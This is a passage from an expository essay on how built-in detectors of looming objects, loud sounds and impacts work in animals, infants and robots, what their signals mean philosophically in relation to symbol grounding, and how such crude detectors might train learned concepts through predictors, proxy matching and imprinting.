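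The evidence on human infants leaves the same doubt. Thieu, Ayzenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Visual looming is a primitive for human emotion*, cite earlier findings that babies begin to blink at looming objects at 4 to 6 months old. By then they have seen many things approach. In their own study, the researchers showed 58 infants aged 6 to 11 months pictures of snakes, spiders, butterflies and rabbits that expanded as if they would arrive in 3 to 8 seconds. They then compared the infants' blinks with the output of a small artificial network modelled on the looming neurons of the fruit fly.

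The network is very simple, and other researchers had trained it to detect collisions. It takes the motion in a video, separated into up, down, left and right, and passes a single filter across each frame to find places where motion spreads outwards. It then adds up 256 filter outputs to estimate the probability of a collision. This estimate separated the moments when several infants blinked from the rest of the videos with a score of 0.902, which means that it would be higher for a randomly chosen moment of frequent blinking than for a randomly chosen other moment about 90 per cent of the time. Chance would be 50 per cent. Tau and the locust formula also predicted the blinks, and combining all three worked better.

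Thieu and colleagues also used the network to predict brain scans of 15 adults who watched expanding rings. In the superior colliculus, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was only 0.119, but the researchers estimated that the recordings were too noisy for any model to do noticeably better. Tau and the locust formula did not improve these predictions. The findings suggest that a tiny fixed circuit could be enough to produce the infants' reaction. They don't show that babies are born with one, and Thieu and colleagues caution that the fly's circuit and the vertebrate's perform similar computations but differ in structure.

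### Loud sounds

A microphone delivers a stream of pressure readings. The usual measure of how strong a sound is at a given moment is its *short-time energy*, the sum of the squared readings over a brief window:

*E* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ².

At 16,000 readings per second, a 10-millisecond window contains 160 readings. Engineers normally convert the window's energy *E* to decibels using *L* = 10 log₁₀(*E*/*E*₀), where *E*₀ is a fixed reference. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the energy.

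With only a threshold on *L*, the detector would fire for as long as someone ran a vacuum cleaner. Most crashes and blasts are also sudden, so a better detector adds a second condition, for example that *L* has risen by at least 20 decibels within the last 20 milliseconds. A pot landing on tiles meets both conditions, while a teaspoon dropped in a silent kitchen meets only the second. If *L* is measured over too short a window, the slow pressure changes in a low rumble look like a series of sudden sounds. With a 10-millisecond window, the measured level of a steady 20-hertz hum swings by more than 8 decibels, so it helps to filter out the lowest frequencies first.

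The mammalian *startle reflex* has much the same two conditions. A sudden loud noise makes an animal's muscles contract within tens of milliseconds, through a pathway with only a few connections in the brainstem. If the sound reaches the same loudness gradually, the animal startles much less or not at all. A hard tap or a sudden drop can also trigger the reflex, so it is closer to a detector of high-energy events than to a detector of noise. The reflex weakens when the sound repeats or when a faint sound comes shortly before it. Weakening with repetition would help a robot in a house with a drummer, but it would also make the robot less responsive during a series of real explosions.

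Loudness depends on distance as well as on the event. In the open, the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a cupboard door closing one metre from the microphone can register as strongly as a crash eight metres away that is 18 decibels louder at its source. Distance affects the rise in level less, because moving the microphone away lowers the sound before and after the rise by the same number of decibels, provided both come from the same place. Tau similarly removes distance from the visual problem by taking a ratio.

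Tau also has a version for hearing. The intensity *I* of a steady sound is inversely proportional to the square of the distance to its source. If the source approaches at a constant speed and will hit in time *t*, *I* is proportional to 1/*t*² and grows at the rate 2*I*/*t*, so *t* is 2*I* divided by that rate. The robot could use this for a humming drone or an electric scooter, but not for a falling pot, which is silent.

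The microphone also measures only the small part of an impact's energy that becomes sound. A 3-kilogram pot that falls 1.5 metres lands with 44 joules of energy whether it hits tiles or a basket of laundry, but it makes hardly any noise when it lands in the laundry. If the same pot hits the robot's padded arm, the microphone may register little, and the detector has to rely on its force sensors.

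### Impacts and artificial pain

A robot arm experiences large forces even when nothing touches it, because its motors have to support its weight and accelerate it. A collision detector therefore looks for the force that the arm's own motion does not explain. For each joint, the controller calculates the torque, or turning force, that the motor would need to produce the observed motion if the arm were touching nothing. This includes the torque needed to accelerate the arm, hold it up against gravity, overcome friction and counter the pull of the other moving joints. The controller then subtracts the torque that the motor actually supplies:

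*T*(outside) = *T*(expected) − *T*(measured).

In free motion the difference stays near zero. If someone pushes at a right angle on the end of a half-metre forearm with a force of 20 newtons, the difference at the elbow is 10 newton-metres. The detector fires if the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction.

The calculation needs the joint's acceleration, which is hard to measure well. Most arms measure only joint angles, and calculating acceleration from them twice magnifies every small error. A common solution is to track momentum instead. The controller adds up the torques it can account for, works out how much momentum the arm should have, and compares this with the momentum it calculates from the joint speeds. If *r* is the resulting estimate of the outside torque, it follows the true value according to

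d*r*/d*t* = *K*(*T*(outside) − *r*),

where *K* is a number that the engineer chooses. With *K* at 50 per second, a sudden push of 10 newton-metres crosses a threshold of 5 after 14 milliseconds and a threshold of 8 after 32. An arm that moves at one metre per second travels 14 millimetres in the first case and 32 in the second before the robot even begins to brake. A larger *K* shortens the delay but lets more noise through.

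This detector depends on how accurate the controller's estimate of the arm's load is. If a pan is 2 kilograms heavier than estimated, holding it half a metre from the elbow produces an unexplained torque of about 10 newton-metres, the same as the push. The speed at which the torque rises helps to tell them apart, since a blow usually raises it much faster than slowly lifting a pan does. The detector is also less sensitive to contact close to a joint. The same 20-newton push 5 centimetres from the elbow produces only 1 newton-metre, so the arm could trap someone's finger there without the detector firing.

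*Electronic skin*, a flexible sheet with many small sensors for pressure, stretch or temperature, can cover such places. An engineer can give each patch its own threshold and connect the patches so that a strong signal stops the nearest motor without going through the robot's main computer. The skin can also show where the contact happened, which joint torques reveal only indirectly.

Some designs copy *nociceptors*, the nerve endings that respond to damaging pressure, heat or chemicals. Engineers can build an artificial one from a *memristor*, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. A weak or brief signal hardly changes the memristor, but a strong or long one lowers its resistance until it lets a pulse through. It then takes some time to recover. After a very strong signal, a smaller one may be enough to trigger it, much as a light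 touch hurts on sunburnt skin. Engineers often call these devices pain sensors because of this pattern of response, but the name doesn't imply that the robot feels anything.

The drop in threshold is useful for a robot. If a blow cracks its arm casing, the robot should handle that spot more carefully until someone repairs it. A sensor whose threshold drops in this way still counts as built in, like the self-adjusting loudness threshold.

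### Looming detectors on robots and drones

In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Claire Rind and David Bramwell built a computer model of the locust circuit that detects approaching objects without calculating angles. Each unit in the first layer responds when the brightness changes at one point in the image. It sends excitation forwards and, slightly later, inhibition to its neighbours. The edges of an approaching object move outwards faster and faster, so they eventually reach new units before the inhibition arrives. The inhibition more easily suppresses the response to an edge that moves across the view at a steady speed. A final unit adds up the remaining excitation, and a separate signal suppresses this unit if too much of the image changes at once. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* reports that researchers later applied the model to collision avoidance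 in roving robots.

Such a model suits a small robot because it does not need to recognise particular objects or measure distance, but it also has the limits of the neuron it copies. *Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic* models two neighbouring locust neurons for robots that must avoid one another. The first responds to approaching objects that are lighter or darker than the background, and the second only to darker ones. A detector based on the second would ignore some harmless movements of bright objects, but it could also miss a white plate falling past a dark cupboard. The mice in Yilmaz and Meister's experiments had a similar weakness.

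The detector in *Robust Looming Spatial Localization in Dim Light via Daubechies Wavelet-Fused ON/OFF Pathways* (2026) is based on a neuron in the crab. In one test, small robots carried black stickers 4 and 8 centimetres in diameter towards the detector, and its output crossed the threshold significantly earlier for the larger sticker, as the crab's neuron does for larger objects. This is expected if the detector responds to image size, because a disc of twice the diameter approaching at the same speed reaches any given angle twice as long before impact. A detector that used tau would give roughly the same warning time for both. In a kitchen, a size-based detector would leave a robot less time to avoid a falling knife than a falling tray.

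Engineers can also build the computation into the electronics. *Memristor-based biomimetic compound eye for real-time collision detection* describes a memristor device based on the locust formula, in which one signal grows as the image's edges move faster and another shrinks as the image gets larger. A device like this could respond without sending whole images to a processor, which would save time and power on a small drone.

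The camera can also limit detection. An ordinary camera that takes 30 frames per second captures only about three images in the last tenth of a second before the ball arrives, and the ball moves 17 centimetres between them. Instead of recording frames, each pixel in an *event camera* sends a signal, or event, as soon as its own brightness changes by more than a set amount. Each event is timed to within a small fraction of a millisecond. A dark ball approaching against a pale wall produces a ring of events that spreads outwards, which is close to the input the locust model uses.

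On a drone, though, the whole scene produces events whenever the drone turns or speeds up. The detector has to estimate the drone's own motion, usually with the help of its gyroscopes, and remove the events that this motion explains. The remaining events come mainly from objects that are moving by themselves. The collision detector in a robot arm similarly subtracts the torques caused by the arm's own movement. On a drone, this subtraction also removes the events from a wall that grows in the image only because the drone is approaching it, so avoiding the wall requires a separate detector or an ordinary map.

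### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold gives more warning. Locusts' critical angles range from 15 to 40 degrees, and the ball in the table reaches the smallest 152 milliseconds before impact and the largest only 55 milliseconds before. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to move out of the way, its detector has to respond when the ball is 5.7 degrees wide, and many harmless things in a house look that large. A child 40 centimetres wide who runs up for a hug at 2 metres per second reaches 24 degrees almost half a second before contact, so a threshold on the angle alone would make the robot react to the child with more time left before contact than it would to the ball. A threshold on tau would treat them alike, since tau depends on the time left, but neither measure depends on how heavy or hard the object is.

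It can be difficult to tell whether something is approaching in ordinary video. Thieu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to use the outputs of their fly-based network to pick out clips in which something approached the camera. They trained it on 1,315 clips and tested it on 332 others. It scored 0.739, on the same scale as the 0.902 for infants' blinks.

The error rates this score implies for a robot depend on how the classifier's outputs are distributed. If they formed two bell curves of equal width, one for clips with an approaching object and one for the rest, a threshold that made the two error rates equal would miss about a third of the approaches and raise a false alarm on about a third of the other clips. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to 5 per cent would miss 77 per cent of the approaches, while lowering it to miss only 5 per cent would raise a false alarm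 on 77 per cent of the other clips. The clips came from a collection made to study emotion, so a detector designed for one camera in one kitchen should do better, but lowering its threshold to catch more approaches would still cause more false alarms.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability of a real collision, given the detector's current reading. If the robot does nothing, its expected loss is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it reacts, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, assuming that the reaction always works. It should therefore react whenever

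*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should react whenever the probability is above 1 per cent. When the probability is just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 reactions will be unnecessary. This is reasonable if the robot only pauses for a second, but much less so if it jerks backwards while carrying hot soup.

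A second detector can help if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 per cent of collisions and raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless approaches, and their errors are independent. If the robot reacts only when both fire, false alarms fall to 1 per cent but misses rise to 36 per cent. If it reacts when either fires, misses fall to 4 per cent but false alarms rise to 19 per cent. Two looming detectors that use the same camera will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The robot also couldn't wait for its noise detector to confirm a falling pot, because the pot makes a noise only when it lands.

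## What a detector's signal means, and whether it counts as grounding

The looming formula determines when the robot's detector fires, but not what the signal stands for. Philosophers have argued for decades about the same question in animals, with the frog as their standard example.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Frogs find prey and avoid enemies mainly by sight. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain. They looked for the stimulus that made each fibre most active, then for the feature of that stimulus the activity depended on, so that changing anything else had little effect. This feature was usually a pattern of local changes in brightness rather than the brightness itself.

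One kind of fibre responded best when a dark object, smaller than the fibre's patch of the view, entered the patch, stopped and then moved about intermittently. Changing the lighting or moving a picture of grass and flowers behind the object made no difference. The picture alone produced no response. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

A fly excites the fibre, but so does any other small, dark object that moves in the right way. Bergman, who writes on how mental states get their content, lists three things that the frog's inner state might represent: a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. A BB pellet might trigger the state just as reliably, yet it seems wrong to say that the state represents pellets. The frog's ordinary life doesn't settle which of the three the state represents, because most small, dark, darting things in a pond are flies,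 and flies are food.

Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same puzzle for the neurons that dragonflies use to track prey. These neurons might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. One response is to accept that there is no fact about which of these they represent. According to the paper, we would then probably have to say the same about many states in the human brain, which fits badly with cognitive science.

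The signal from the robot's looming detector could also mean at least three things: that a patch of the image is growing rapidly, that an object is on a collision course, or that something is about to do damage. A falling pot fits all three. A child running up for a hug fits the first two, and a car driving towards the viewer on a television screen fits only the first.

How accurate a detector appears to be depends greatly on what its signal is taken to mean. Suppose a robot's detector fires 200 times in a week, always in response to a growing image. In 126 of those cases an object was about to touch the robot, and in 6 of the 126 it would have caused damage. The same circuit, behaving the same way, is correct every time if the signal means "growing image", 63 per cent of the time if it means "collision course", and 3 per cent of the time if it means "damage".

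### Causes and functions

According to a simple causal theory, a signal means whatever reliably causes it, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature. This leaves no room for error. If pellets reliably trigger the frog's signal, then the signal means "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the robot's detector could never give a false alarm, because whatever set it off would be part of its meaning. A causal theory also needs a way to pick out which cause the signal means, since the pot, the light it reflects and the pixel values all help to cause it.

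The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a signal's meaning depends only on what causes it while the animal is learning to use it, so the signal can be wrong when something else causes it later. But the frog's fibres may have had no learning period, and a looming formula that an engineer wrote certainly had none. The factory-trained network did have one, but if all its training clips showed foam balls, it isn't obvious that its signal should mean "foam ball" from then on.

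On *teleological* theories, what a state represents depends instead on the functions of the systems that produce or use it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). A thing's function is usually understood as what it was selected for, as hearts were selected for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise. This allows for error, because a system can fail to do what it was selected to do. If the frog's fibres were selected for finding flies, their response to the pellet is a mistake.

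The function may be as indeterminate as the content. Frogs whose fibres responded to small dark moving things had more offspring because those things were flies and flies are nutritious, so all three descriptions fit what natural selection favoured. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this the main objection to the approach, and defenders of the approach answer it in different ways. Those who focus on the system that uses the signal might say it means "food", since snapping and swallowing help the frog only if it catches food. Those who focus on the system that produces the signal might prefer "small, dark and moving", since the eye can detect those features.

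The robot has no evolutionary history, but its manufacturer built the detector for a purpose and could write that purpose down. If the specification is "fire when an object will touch the robot within half a second", firing at the child is a correct detection and firing at the television is a false alarm. The designer can therefore settle what the frog's ancestry leaves open. The manufacturer may also have done something like selection. If it tested five versions and kept the one whose robots suffered the least damage, it selected that version for preventing damage, even though the version responds to image growth.

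A detector's specification can conflict with the way it was trained or tested. The specification might call for detecting contact while the tests checked for damage, or the people who labelled the training clips might have marked whatever looked frightening. An engineer would treat the conflict as a fault to correct before the product ships, but a philosopher would have to decide which source determines what the signal means.

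Many philosophers would add that if a robot's purpose comes from its designer, the meaning of its signals does too, and is not the robot's own. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi extend this to machines that evolve in simulation. They argue that a programmer chooses the starting population, the environment and the formula that determines which machines survive, so any purpose that emerges is still the programmer's. This argument is part of a stricter demand they make of every attempt to solve the grounding problem.

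### Taddeo and Floridi's requirement

In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how an artificial agent could work out meanings for its own symbols autonomously and from scratch. They argued that a solution must satisfy a *zero semantical commitment condition*, which has three clauses:

1. No innatism: the agent must not start with any meanings already installed.
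2. No externalism: nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside.
3. The agent may have its own capacities, including perceptual and computational ones, provided that these do not already involve meaning.

Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals and found that all of them broke the condition that no meaning be brought in from outside. The first was Harnad's. They imagined a robot with a camera that is supposed to learn a category such as "quadruped animal" by extracting what its images have in common. If the robot's neural network learns from labelled examples, the person who labelled them has supplied the category. If it learns without labels, it still needs "built-in biases and feature-detectors" to reach the desired result, and someone has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. Taddeo and Floridi count both as meaning brought in from outside.

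They also rejected an agent that learned by trial and error from rewards, because the programmer had decided what counted as success. A robot recorded its distance from objects over time and grouped its experiences by the shape of the resulting curves. They rejected it too, because the programmer had provided the coordinate system.

The looming detector could count as either a permitted or a forbidden resource. The third clause permits perceptual capacities, and a circuit that divides an angle by its rate of growth seems to be one. But the complaint against Harnad treats feature detectors as forbidden. Taddeo and Floridi's own solution suggests a more lenient reading. *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) describes a robot called FOTOC with a light sensor on each side. It enters one internal state in any dark place, however dark, and another in any light place. A sensor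 that distinguishes dark from light is a crude detector, and the looming circuit differs from it mainly in doing more arithmetic.

The robot FOTOC has two parts. One moves around and senses the room, and each kind of action or input puts it into a particular internal state. The other observes these states and attaches symbols to them. When the robot turns left, the first meaning of the attached symbol is the state that turning left produces. The purpose of the turn doesn't matter, so a random or mistaken turn would give the symbol the same meaning. Taddeo and Floridi argue that the robot therefore needs no built-in goals or standards, and that their solution meets the condition.

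If FOTOC's sensors are acceptable, then so is a looming detector that only feeds a number into the robot's network. The detector is harder to defend if the manufacturer uses it to reward the robot or correct its predictions, because it then sets a standard of right and wrong that the robot did not work out for itself. Taddeo and Floridi objected to the same thing in the agent that learned from rewards. So the detector probably breaks their condition when it is used to train the robot, which is the role that matters most here.

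### Objections to the requirement

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing could meet the condition, including FOTOC. A symbol has a meaning only if an agent can use it rightly or wrongly, which requires the agent to have goals. If FOTOC has goals, someone built them in or supplied them. If it has none, it resembles a sunflower turning towards the sun, which is Taddeo and Floridi's own example of behaviour that needs no meaning. Müller also notes that Taddeo and Floridi first claim only "proto-meanings" for the robot's states and later call them meanings.

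He adds that the condition excludes the way meaning probably arose in nature. Over many generations, animals could have developed signals about the food and shelter they needed, but each new animal would then inherit some of that meaning, and the first clause forbids innate meaning. This objection seems weaker than the first, because Taddeo and Floridi say a good solution should include an evolutionary process. They would still have to explain why a meaning that evolved in an agent's ancestors does not count as pre-installed in the agent.

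Müller (2009) goes further in *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, arguing that anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer is committed to innate meaning. If the computer works on meaningful symbols, they must have had meaning before it started. If it works on meaningless ones, none of its processes is about anything until grounding has taken place, yet grounding requires a process that is about something. This is more an argument against the computer theory of mind than a defence of built-in detectors. Harnad would reject its starting point for a robot, since he denies that a sensor or feature detector is a symbol.

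*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the grounding problem ill-posed because it assumes that thinking starts with symbols that then need meanings. In 2008, the roboticist Luc Steels declared the problem solved, citing robots that used their own bodies and sensors to develop a shared vocabulary. Müller was not convinced, because the experimenters had decided what counted as successful communication. He thinks researchers should separate two problems. The "easy" one is how to reproduce in a machine what meaning enables people to do. The "hard" one is how physical processes give rise to meaning and to the experience of understanding something. He considers only the easy one urgent.

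### Meaning from relations alone

Everyone discussed so far assumes that a symbol gets its meaning through a connection with the thing it stands for. A rival view is that meaning comes mainly from a symbol's relations to other symbols. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* defends a version of this view based on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words, images or sounds. Similar items get similar lists, so "cat" is closer to "kitten" than to "truck". The paper's hypothesis is that networks trained separately on text, images, sound or brain recordings arrange their embeddings in much the same pattern.

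One experiment in the review gave a simulated learner some known pairs of words and images. The learner then had to match two new words to two new images by comparing how similar each was to the items it already knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some algorithms can match representations by their structure without any known pairs, though less reliably.

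The paper's explanation is that words that occur together tend to refer to things that occur together. People who describe a hike mention mountains and trails because they came across both, and photographs of hikes show both for the same reason. The paper proposes that a language model's words are grounded if they co-occur in the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes.

The second condition matters because structure alone can leave a meaning open. Suppose a robot has three concepts, and the similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.2 between A and C. Swapping A and C changes none of these numbers, so they can't determine which is "pot" and which is "lamp". A single reliable link between A and pots would settle it. Large sets of concepts are usually less symmetrical, but even a unique position in the pattern doesn't guarantee that a word refers to anything.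 The paper points out that "dragon" has almost the same position in English and Portuguese, and that images of dragons sit close to images of serpents and monsters.

The paper also describes less interesting possible causes of the shared pattern. Many networks use similar training methods, which can push their embeddings into similar shapes, and some common measures exaggerate the resemblance. The data also reflect human senses, since cameras record light that people can see and microphones record sounds that people can hear. A robot's camera images may therefore line up well with language, but there is less reason to expect this of its elbow's torque readings, which people rarely describe.

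Harnad answers that even rich structure is not enough without sensorimotor contact. A system picks out a pot among real objects by using its sensors and limbs, and a pattern inside the system cannot do that. His Chinese dictionary, for example, has a great deal of structure but no sensorimotor contact with the things its words refer to.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated that example for language models. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. If one islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, they argued, the octopus cannot understand them, because it has no experience of coconuts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* replies that an octopus with a camera could arrange its own images by similarity, find how they line up with the islanders' words, and so infer what a coconut looks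 like without ever seeing one. This is a good reply to the claim that the octopus would need to encounter a coconut, but giving the octopus a camera concedes much of what Harnad asks for.

### What text-trained language models show

Text contains far more information about the physical world than many critics expected. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) cites studies in which language models trained only on text represented colours much as people perceive them, tracked where things were in a story, and inferred which actions were possible in a situation.

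In their own experiment, Milano and Nolfi trained an agent that learned what instructions mean only by acting on them, then compared its embeddings of the instructions with those from several language models. The agent acted in a simulated grid world of coloured balls, boxes and keys. The 108 instructions combined six phrases, such as "pick up" and "avoid", with three kinds of object and six colours. The agent began with no information about how the words were related, and its embeddings were shaped by learning to imitate 10,000 demonstrations from a program that always carried out the instructions correctly. On a measure based on each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, the agent scored between 0.70 and 0.73 against models such as LLaMA and Qwen, close to the language models' scores against one another. Neighbours picked at random would score about 0.14. The match with BERT, an older language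 model, was much weaker.

Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence against the view that grounded knowledge requires direct experience. Some of the agreement may simply come from shared wording, since "pick up the red ball" and "pick up the red box" have most of their words in common, and any system that registers those words will place the two instructions close together. The agent's world was also tiny. Even so, the result suggests that learning from text and learning from action can produce a similar arrangement of concepts.

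A similar arrangement of concepts doesn't settle what they refer to, since Harnad and the defenders of relational meaning disagree about exactly that. It also doesn't produce a reaction. A text-trained model might correctly explain why the pot on the shelf is likely to fall, but the robot would still need a connection from its camera image to the model's concept, and another from the concept to the circuit that makes the robot back away. Training on captioned images can supply the first connection, but it does so by adding sensory data, which a text-only model doesn't have.

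### Which disputes matter for a design

The manufacturer can ignore Taddeo and Floridi's condition. They ask whether an agent could ground its symbols autonomously, and they say that the strategies they reject may work in actual machines. A manufacturer that wants a robot to avoid falling pots has no reason to make it discover the danger without help. The manufacturer also doesn't need to solve Müller's hard problem, because the robot would move the same way whether or not it understood anything.

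The frog puzzle matters in practice because the manufacturer has to decide which firings count as mistakes before it can set a threshold or measure an error rate, though it doesn't need a theory of content to do so. The same decision affects anything that learns from the detector. A network that learns to predict every firing will learn about children and television screens as well as pots. If the manufacturer wants the network to learn a concept of danger, it has to find some way to exclude the children and screens.

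The dispute between Harnad and the relational view also matters in practice, because it is partly about how much sensory contact a learner needs. If the patterns in language and vision are very similar, a robot with a language model might need only a few reliable links between words and camera images to connect the rest. If the patterns match poorly, or if the important concepts depend on force and balance, the robot will need many more links. Researchers could measure how many a particular robot needs without deciding whether the result counts as meaning.

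## How a crude detector can train a learned concept

A link between a learned concept and a fixed circuit has to be trained, and a built-in detector can provide the training signal even if it fires late and is often wrong. Byrnes and Cannell have each described how this might work in the brain, and an engineer could copy most of it.

### The short-term predictor

Byrnes calls the learner a *short-term predictor*. It receives many signals, the *context*, from what the agent is currently seeing, thinking and planning. It sends out a single number, the *output*, along a line whose position the genome or the manufacturer fixed in advance. A moment later, a fixed circuit sends it another signal, the *supervisor*, which indicates what the output should have been. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* equates the three with the input, output and label of ordinary supervised learning.

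Byrnes's usual example is a fear of spiders. Suppose the context has only three lines. One is active at the sight of a spider, one whenever the person thinks of spiders for any reason, and one whenever the person is in the cellar. The predictor multiplies each line's activity by a weight and adds the results. All the weights start at zero. A spider scuttles across the cellar floor, a crude detector in the brainstem fires, and the person's heart races. The label is 1 and the prediction was 0, so the error is 1. Each weight then changes by

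learning rate × (label − prediction) × activity of that line.

With a learning rate of 0.1, all three weights rise to 0.1. On the next visit there is no spider, so only the cellar line is active. The prediction is 0.1 and the label is 0, so the cellar's weight drops to 0.09. After many visits of both kinds, the cellar's weight approaches zero. The other two lines were always active together, so they end up with a weight of about 0.5 each.

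The predictor compares each label with the context from perhaps 0.3 seconds earlier, so it learns to send its output before the detector fires. The context can contain any amount of irrelevant material, because lines that don't help to predict the label end up with little weight. The scheme therefore gets around Turner's obstacle. The genome has to specify the output line, the supervisor line and the learning rule, but not which of the context lines will come to mean "spider".

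A hard-wired looming detector works from birth, whereas a predictor works only after a few bad experiences. But the predictor can learn cues that no ancestor encountered, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave.

### How a prediction sets off the reaction

If someone tells you there is a spider behind you, the sight line and the detector are both inactive, but the line for thinking about spiders is active and the predictor outputs 0.5. To explain why this is frightening, Byrnes proposes that the fixed circuit contains a switch. By default, the circuit is in *defer-to-predictor mode* and reacts according to the predictor's output. When it has strong evidence of its own, it changes to *override mode* and does not use the predictor's output.

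*The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, from the same series by Byrnes, illustrates the switch with digestion. An animal that expects food starts making digestive enzymes because its predictor's output is high. The fixed circuit overrides the predictor and increases production if the animal is already eating and has too few enzymes, or stops production if the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has arrived.

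In the default mode, the predictor's output is also its own label. As long as the context stays the same, the error is zero and the weights don't change, so the predictor learns mainly from overrides. An empty cellar therefore no longer supplies a label of 0 by itself, and the cellar's weight falls only if the fixed circuit cancels the mild alarm. When the context does change, the newer prediction serves as the label for the older one. The predictor can therefore learn to give a warning when a spider appears, before any bite, and then when a web appears, before any spider.

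The arrangement can also preserve a mistake. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, points out that if merely thinking of a spider causes alarm, the brain may never get a signal that garden spiders are harmless, even after thousands of encounters. He thinks exposure therapy works by forcing an override. He gives the example of David Burns, a writer on exposure therapy who was afraid of heights at school. A teacher had Burns stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. It suddenly did after about 15 minutes of terror, and he enjoyed working on ladders from then on. On Byrnes's reading, a fixed circuit eventually cancelled the alarm because nothing was happening, which gave the predictor a large error to learn from. He admits that this is speculation piled on speculation.

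### Keeping daydreams out of the lesson

A label doesn't indicate which of the person's thoughts at the time it arrives are relevant. In Byrnes's example, he is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of his eye. Most of the active context lines concern Swift, so a simple update would make him afraid of her.

His solution has two parts. First, the spider detector triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes towards the spider and forces attention onto what they see. The person stops daydreaming and thinks about the spider before much learning has happened. Second, the predictor's learning rate is zero unless the person is attending to visual input. While the person is imagining or remembering something, the predictor still runs and can cause a fright, but its weights don't change.

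The second part also preserves the fear of unseen spiders. Suppose you spend an evening talking about spiders, and the fixed circuit keeps cancelling the alarm because none has appeared. If the predictor learned from those cancellations, its weight for thinking about spiders would fall towards zero, and its weight for seeing one would rise towards 1 over the next few sightings to compensate. The predictor would then respond only to visible spiders, and the detector can already respond to those.

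Byrnes is less sure about this part of his account than about the predictor, and he doesn't know how the brain would adjust the learning rate. A programmer can easily do it in software by multiplying the rate by one or zero, depending on what the system is processing.

### Proxy matching

Cannell arrived at a similar scheme, proxy matching, while replying to Turner. A *proxy* is a simple signal that usually coincides with the thing the designer cares about. Here, the genome supplies a crude detector as a proxy for a concept that the brain has yet to learn. During a *critical period*, a limited time in which the detector can train a learned response, the brain finds the learned circuit that best matches the proxy and connects it to the reaction. The learned circuit then gradually takes over. The proxy only has to pick out the right candidate early, when all the candidates are still rough,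 so it doesn't have to match the adult concept in detail.

Cannell suggested that very loud sounds and fast, large movements could serve as proxies for danger, since they tend to accompany events with a lot of kinetic energy. Simple visual circuits could also detect cliffs. An animal could then start to learn what is dangerous long before it understood injury or death.

Cannell and Byrnes compared their ideas in the comments on *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, an older forum post by Byrnes. In Cannell's account of the matching, the brain finds the cortical neurons whose firing correlates best with the proxy and connects the reaction to them. Byrnes restated this in terms of his predictor. The superior colliculus computes whether the current view fits the proxy and sends the result to part of the amygdala as a label. A learner there learns to predict that label from high-level visual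 signals. Both the proxy and the learner's output then go to the circuits that trigger the reaction. The learner could also stop updating after a critical period, and the proxy could lose influence as the animal grows up, but Byrnes thought both features were optional.

Cannell thought the proxy had to lose its influence, because the learned version should be better in every respect. That seems right for attachment, since an older chick that still responded to the proxy would wander off after any large moving object. The argument is less convincing for danger. The adult mice in Yilmaz and Meister's experiments still ran from an expanding disc, and keeping a crude detector as a last resort usually does an animal little harm beyond some unnecessary running.

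A reader asked Cannell whether any of this showed that the genome could reliably locate a learned concept. Cannell replied that the process was reasonably reliable only if the animal's early environment was normal, and that his theory predicted the failures in other environments. His main evidence was imprinting.

### Chicks, goslings and boots

Soon after hatching, chicks and goslings learn to recognise their mother and follow her. If she is missing during this period, they may become attached to a person or even a glider instead. Cannell's explanation is that a built-in proxy detects little more than a large, persistent, nearby moving thing, which is almost always a parent. Once the proxy has trained the learned circuit, the bird follows only its parent or a very good imitation.

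Byrnes works through the same case as an exercise in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, and says he hasn't read the literature deeply. In his model, the gosling has a predictor whose output means "mommy". From 13 to 16 hours after hatching, whenever a crude image detector finds something mother-like, the detector sends the predictor a high label, which trains it on what the gosling is looking at. After that, the error signal is always zero, so the predictor stops learning. It still fires in proportion to how closely the view matches what it learned, and a fixed circuit rewards the gosling for being near a good match. If the only mother-like object during those three hours was a boot, the gosling follows the boot.

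Experiments with chicks support the general outline. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports that newly hatched chicks are strongly inclined to approach conspicuous moving objects, and that movement and sound attract them most. In *Filial Imprinting*, McCabe (2026) describes chicks that spent 15 minutes with either a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, each lit from inside, and still preferred the familiar object two days later. After four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen, chicks could tell it from another model with similar plumage. A detector that responds to a red box could hardly tell the two models apart, so the chicks must have learned the difference.

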